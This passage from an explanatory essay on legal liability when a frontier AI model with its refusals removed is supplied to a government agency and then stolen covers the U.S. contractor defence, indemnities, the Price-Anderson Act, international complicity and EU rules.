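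A better excuse is that a careful supplier should make the sale before a careless one does. This can justify hosted access with monitoring, because the careful developer can catch misuse that its competitor would ignore. It does little to justify handing over an unprotected copy of the model, because the developer can't monitor how the buyer uses it after delivery.

### When the government's orders protect the supplier

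American law gives some suppliers a defence that resembles the argument about informed buyers. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch should not have opened outwards, because water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

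The case reached the country's highest court as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). By five votes to four, the justices held that a supplier of military equipment does not answer under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

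Congress lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but not over choices that the law leaves to officials' discretion. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that choosing a military design is such a choice, since it may trade safety for effectiveness in combat. If families could sue over that choice, the manufacturer would raise its prices and the government would pay after all. Without the condition about warnings, suppliers would have a reason to hide dangers, since disclosing one might lose them the contract and hiding it would carry no risk.

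The government contractor defence does not cover everything the government buys. If an official orders a stock helicopter by model number, the government has not decided which way its escape hatch should open, so the family of a pilot killed because of the hatch can still sue the manufacturer. Most sales of frontier models are similar, because the agency buys, unchanged, a model the developer designed for all its customers.

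The copy without refusals is closer to Boyle's helicopter, because the agency asked for the dangerous feature. The developer would still have to show that the request was precise. A request for "fewer refusals" probably isn't precise enough, but a list of topics that the model must discuss might be. The developer would also have to show that the model conformed to the request, which is difficult when training has effects that nobody specified. The condition about warnings covers only dangers that the supplier knows about, so a developer can reduce what it must disclose by testing less.

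Justice William Brennan warned in dissent that official approval might amount to "no more than a rubber stamp" from someone who never noticed the defect. His worry seems to apply even more to AI, because an official cannot read a model's weights the way they can read a drawing of a hatch. No court is known to have applied the defence to a frontier model.

In April 2026 the justices kept the defence narrow. Fluor, a military contractor, provided services at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a worker there who was a Taliban operative, built a suicide bomb on the base, partly with tools he did not need for his job, and killed five people. Army investigators found that Fluor had failed to supervise and escort him as its contract and the base's rules required. Winston Hencely, a soldier whom the blast permanently disabled, sued Fluor for negligence. The lower courts dismissed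 his suit because it arose from combat.

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 to revive a suit against a military contractor. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct that the suit challenges. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that state judges and juries should not second-guess security on a base in a war zone, because it involves the military's own decisions.

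Private contractors run many American government laboratories, including Los Alamos. Under the ruling, if the company that employed the technician ignored the agency's security rules, it could not escape a suit over the stolen model merely because it was working for the government. The developer might face a similar claim if the contract left it to the developer to encrypt the files and it did not, because the government would not have ordered that omission.

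### Does a government test count as approval?

CAISI's testing agreements and the June 2026 executive order do not shield a developer from liability if a model the government tested later does harm. Testing a finished model also does not count as approving its specifications in the sense of *Boyle*.

Hencely's case supports the same conclusion. The military had interviewed Nayeb, knew of his past involvement with the Taliban and cleared him to work on the base. That clearance did not protect Fluor from a claim that Fluor itself had supervised him poorly.

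Testing can still affect a lawsuit. If CAISI finds a weakness, or the developer reports one, the government can hardly claim that nobody warned it. A developer could also cite outside tests as evidence that it took reasonable care. But a report of a flaw would hurt the developer's case if it released the model without fixing the flaw, because the report would prove that the developer knew.

Congress can pass a law that makes government review protect a supplier, as it did with the SAFETY Act of 2002. Under the Act, the Department of Homeland Security examines anti-terrorism products, and its approval limits what victims can recover from the seller. Its highest form of approval also creates a presumption that the contractor defence applies. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the American think tank CSIS suggests a similar approval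 system as a way to make AI insurable. Such a system would make the quality of government tests much more important, because a poor test could leave victims without compensation.

### A government promise to pay

An indemnity leaves victims free to sue but changes who pays. Public Law 85-804, which Congress passed in 1958, lets some American agencies promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusual dangers. The military has used it for anthrax vaccine, for example.

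The standard contract term is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984). Under it, the government pays outsiders' claims for death, injury and property damage, and also pays for damage to the contractor's own property. It pays only for risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear", and only for what insurance does not cover. The contract would therefore have to name a risk such as "use of the model by someone who has stolen the weights". If it named only errors by the model, the government would probably not have to pay the hospitals' claims.

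The clause makes only a partial exception for misconduct. If the developer's top managers deliberately hid a flaw, the government would not cover damage to the company's property and could bring its own claims against the company. But it would still cover claims by outsiders, provided the head of the agency found the amount just and reasonable. This protects the hospitals, which did nothing wrong, but taxpayers may pay for the managers' deceit.

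The Pentagon has a separate rule, *Indemnification under research and development contracts*, which covers only losses that arise "from the direct performance of the contract". Losses from a gang's attack with a stolen copy of a model might not qualify. No public contract for a frontier model is known to contain either promise, though many contracts are secret.

### The nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act goes further by deciding in advance who pays for accidents across the nuclear industry. Congress passed it in 1957 to encourage private companies to build reactors, which they were reluctant to do when a single accident could ruin them.

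According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owners of nuclear plants buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner has to contribute, which brings the total to more than $16 billion, where liability is capped. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that Congress would have to approve any further payment, and that an owner contributes at most $24.7 million per reactor each year. With 95 reactors, contributions are limited to about $2.3 billion a year, so the victims of a very large accident could wait almost seven years for the full amount. Congress has extended the scheme to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

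Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, calls the nuclear power industry's liability rules a successful precedent and proposes similar ones for AI. Frontier developers would have to carry insurance and would be liable for the worst accidents, up to a limit, whether or not they were at fault. Nobody else would be liable to the victims. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter regulation.

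Under this rule the developer would pay for the harm to the hospitals, even though the agency's contractor employed the thief. That seems unfair, but it would give the developer a strong reason to inspect the agency's security before delivering the weights, or to insist on hosted access.

The nuclear record is weaker evidence than it looks, because no American accident has exhausted even the private insurance, so the scheme's higher layers are untested. The cap also saves money only for the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that it limits compensation but not the harm itself.

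The scheme would be harder to run for AI than for nuclear power. Instruments can detect a radiation release, but the gang may leave no sign of which model it used. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". The AI industry is also much smaller, so if five frontier developers had to fill a $16 billion pool, each would owe about $3 billion.

Private insurance would not cover much of the harm after a transfer. CSIS reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million of cover and that specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million. More than 60 insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from other policies. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, but to introduce it in stages.

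The existing Act might already cover one kind of AI accident. The Department of Energy's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions and the SAFETY Act* says that the department must indemnify contractors whose work could make them liable to the public for a nuclear incident. The protection can extend to others who are liable for the same incident. OpenAI might therefore be protected if a mistake by its o3 model contributed to a release of plutonium at Los Alamos, but it would not be if someone stole o3 and used it to attack a hospital.

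### How an indemnity affects care

A company has less reason to prevent an accident if it knows someone else will pay for the damage. Suppose that a developer faces a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and that spending another $50 million a year on security and testing would cut the chance to 1%. The expected annual loss would fall from $200 million to $100 million, so a developer that had to pay the whole loss would buy the precautions.

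If the government promises to cover 90% of losses, spending $50 million would reduce the developer's own expected loss only from $20 million to $10 million, so the developer does not spend it. Nobody has acted irrationally, but the public is worse off by an average of $50 million a year.

| Arrangement | What the developer saves by taking precautions | Does it spend the $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
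| Pays the whole loss | $100 million | Yes |
| Government covers 90% | $10 million | No |
| Government covers everything above $300 million | $3 million | No |
| Government covers 90% and charges a fee that matches the risk | $100 million | Yes |
| Government covers 90% and fines it $45 million a year for skipping them | $55 million | Yes |

The row with the $300 million threshold is close to a Public Law 85-804 indemnity for a company with OpenAI's reported insurance, since the government pays only what insurance does not. Bankruptcy can limit a company's losses in much the same way, even without an indemnity. If the company could lose no more than $5 billion before going bankrupt, the precautions would save it at most $50 million, and it would gain nothing by taking them.

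*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes requiring developers to buy the indemnity from the government at a price that reflects their risk. In the example, taking the precautions would cut the fee from $180 million to $90 million. The developer would also save $10 million on its own share, which gives it the full $100 million incentive to take them.

The government would have to know which developers had a 2% annual risk of an accident and which had 1%. It could learn very little from their accident records, because a developer that skipped the precautions would have a 67% chance of going 20 years without an accident, compared with 82% for one that took them. Trout therefore proposes surveying experts, including people at the developers, and rewarding their answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. It gives higher rewards to answers that are more common than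 the respondents predicted, so under certain assumptions respondents do best by answering honestly. It is uncertain whether this would work on people whose employer's fee depends on the answers.

Fines are simpler when an inspector can see whether the developer took the precautions. Under the U.S. Code, nuclear contractors that the Energy Department indemnifies, and their suppliers, are subject to civil penalties if they break the department's safety rules. In the example, a fine would have to cost the developer more than $40 million a year to change its decision, and the government would have to know which precautions to require.

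The Department of Energy (2023) argues that its indemnities support nuclear safety. It was asking Congress to keep the scheme, but the claim is plausible if the indemnity comes with inspections and penalties. The simple calculation also leaves out lost business. A developer with a 90% indemnity still has $1 billion of its own at stake, so it would take the precautions anyway if the accident would also lose it more than $4 billion in business. A large developer could easily lose that much after a public disaster. But it might lose no business if the accident happened on a classified network and nobody outside heard of it, so indemnities for secret work are more worrying than others.

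The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, prefers full liability. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophes their models cause, even without proof of fault. A catastrophe includes 100 deaths, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer of the original model would remain liable after someone else modified it, unless the developer's contribution was too remote. Companies and people who only use the model would not be liable.

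The bill would also cancel any contract term that makes a customer indemnify a frontier developer. It does not mention government customers or stolen weights, so the developer in the hospital case might have to pay even though an agency asked it to remove the safeguards. The developer could raise the contractor defence, because federal law can displace state statutes as well as older state rules. A state probably could not cancel a federal indemnity either, since federal law governs the United States' contracts. The developer would then be liable under the bill, but federal taxpayers would pay, with the effect on care that the example describes.

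### Harm abroad and the European rules

All of these rules are American and concern companies. When one government passes a model to another, international law may also hold the supplying government responsible. Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, applies to a state that helps another commit a wrongful act. The helper must know the circumstances of the act, and the act must also be wrongful if the helper did it. The commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the act. The International Court of Justice treated the rule as part of customary law in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia.

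Suppose the US government gives an ally a copy of a model, and the ally uses it to cut power to a neighbour's cities in breach of international law. Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility would probably apply if American officials knew of the plan and wanted to help. It probably would not if they knew only that the ally wanted better cyber tools. Licensing the developer's own sale would be weaker evidence of help than delivering the weights directly. The article covers only states that help other states, so it would not apply to the developer, or to a case where a gang used the model to attack a hospital. No court is known to have applied it to a transfer of AI.

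Because complicity requires knowledge, a supplier that can read its customer's requests may learn of a wrong and become complicit in it, while one that hands over the weights and doesn't monitor their use can more easily say that it did not know. Judges could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it may be hard to prove that the ignorance was deliberate. It is clearer that a supplier can be morally blamed for giving up monitoring to avoid knowing.

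Of the enacted laws discussed here, only the European Union's AI Act was written for AI. Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a defence ministry lent its system to the ordinary police, the Act would apply to that use. A developer that also sells the underlying model to European businesses must still meet the Act's requirements for that commercial model.

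Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become responsible for the change. Under a rough threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that, so a civilian agency could make a model much more dangerous without the Commission considering it the provider. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures computing power, which can be a poor guide to how dangerous a change is.

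The Act provides for fines and orders but does not compensate victims. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, give injured people a claim over defective software. Under these rules, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control is treated as its manufacturer. This would apply more clearly to an agency that removed the safeguards itself than to a developer that removed them on request.

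| Rule | Main effect | Use for AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor defence | Protects a supplier that followed precise government orders | No known ruling on a frontier model |
| Public Law 85-804 | Government covers named, unusual risks | No known public contract |
| Price-Anderson Act | Pools and caps payment for nuclear accidents | Proposals for an AI version |
| Article 16 | Makes a state answer for helping another state's wrong | No known ruling |
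| EU AI Act | Sets duties for developers and some modifiers | Applies to AI, with an exclusion for defence and national security |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Makes developers pay without proof of fault | A proposal |

### Who answers for the stolen copy?

Under current American law, the hospitals would probably have their best claim against the company that employed the technician, provided the company broke the agency's security rules.

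| Party | Why it may be to blame | Can the hospitals make it pay? | What it can do to prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang and technician | They acted deliberately | In theory, if anyone can find them and they have money | Nothing that anyone could rely on |
| Company running the computers | It supervised the technician badly | Yes, if it was negligent; *Hencely* limits its defences | Limit who can copy the files |
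| Agency | It asked for an unprotected copy and chose the site | Only if its own employees were negligent and the decision was not a matter of discretion | Keep fewer copies, and report the theft |
| Developer | It removed safeguards and may not have checked the site | Perhaps, if it left out a protection that the agency had not ruled out | Narrow the next copy, or offer hosted access |

The hospitals' hardest claim to win would be the one against the agency, because Congress did not allow suits over choices such as how much to spend on security. That claim would be stronger if an agency employee had ignored a specific instruction, such as an order to cancel the technician's access. The developer would raise the contractor defence against any claim about the missing refusals. It would also argue that the theft and the attack were other people's crimes, and the hospitals would reply that security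 is necessary because people commit such crimes.

Efforts to prevent further harm can't wait for these suits to end, because the gang still has the weights. The developer knows the model best, so it could tell hospitals which flaws the model is good at finding and help them repair those first. It can do this only if the agency admits the theft, which an intelligence agency may be slow to do. The developer should deal with that problem before delivery, when it can still refuse to hand over the weights. It could insist that the agency report any loss of the weights within a day, let cleared staff inspect the site and accept a copy that stops working unless both sides renew its key.
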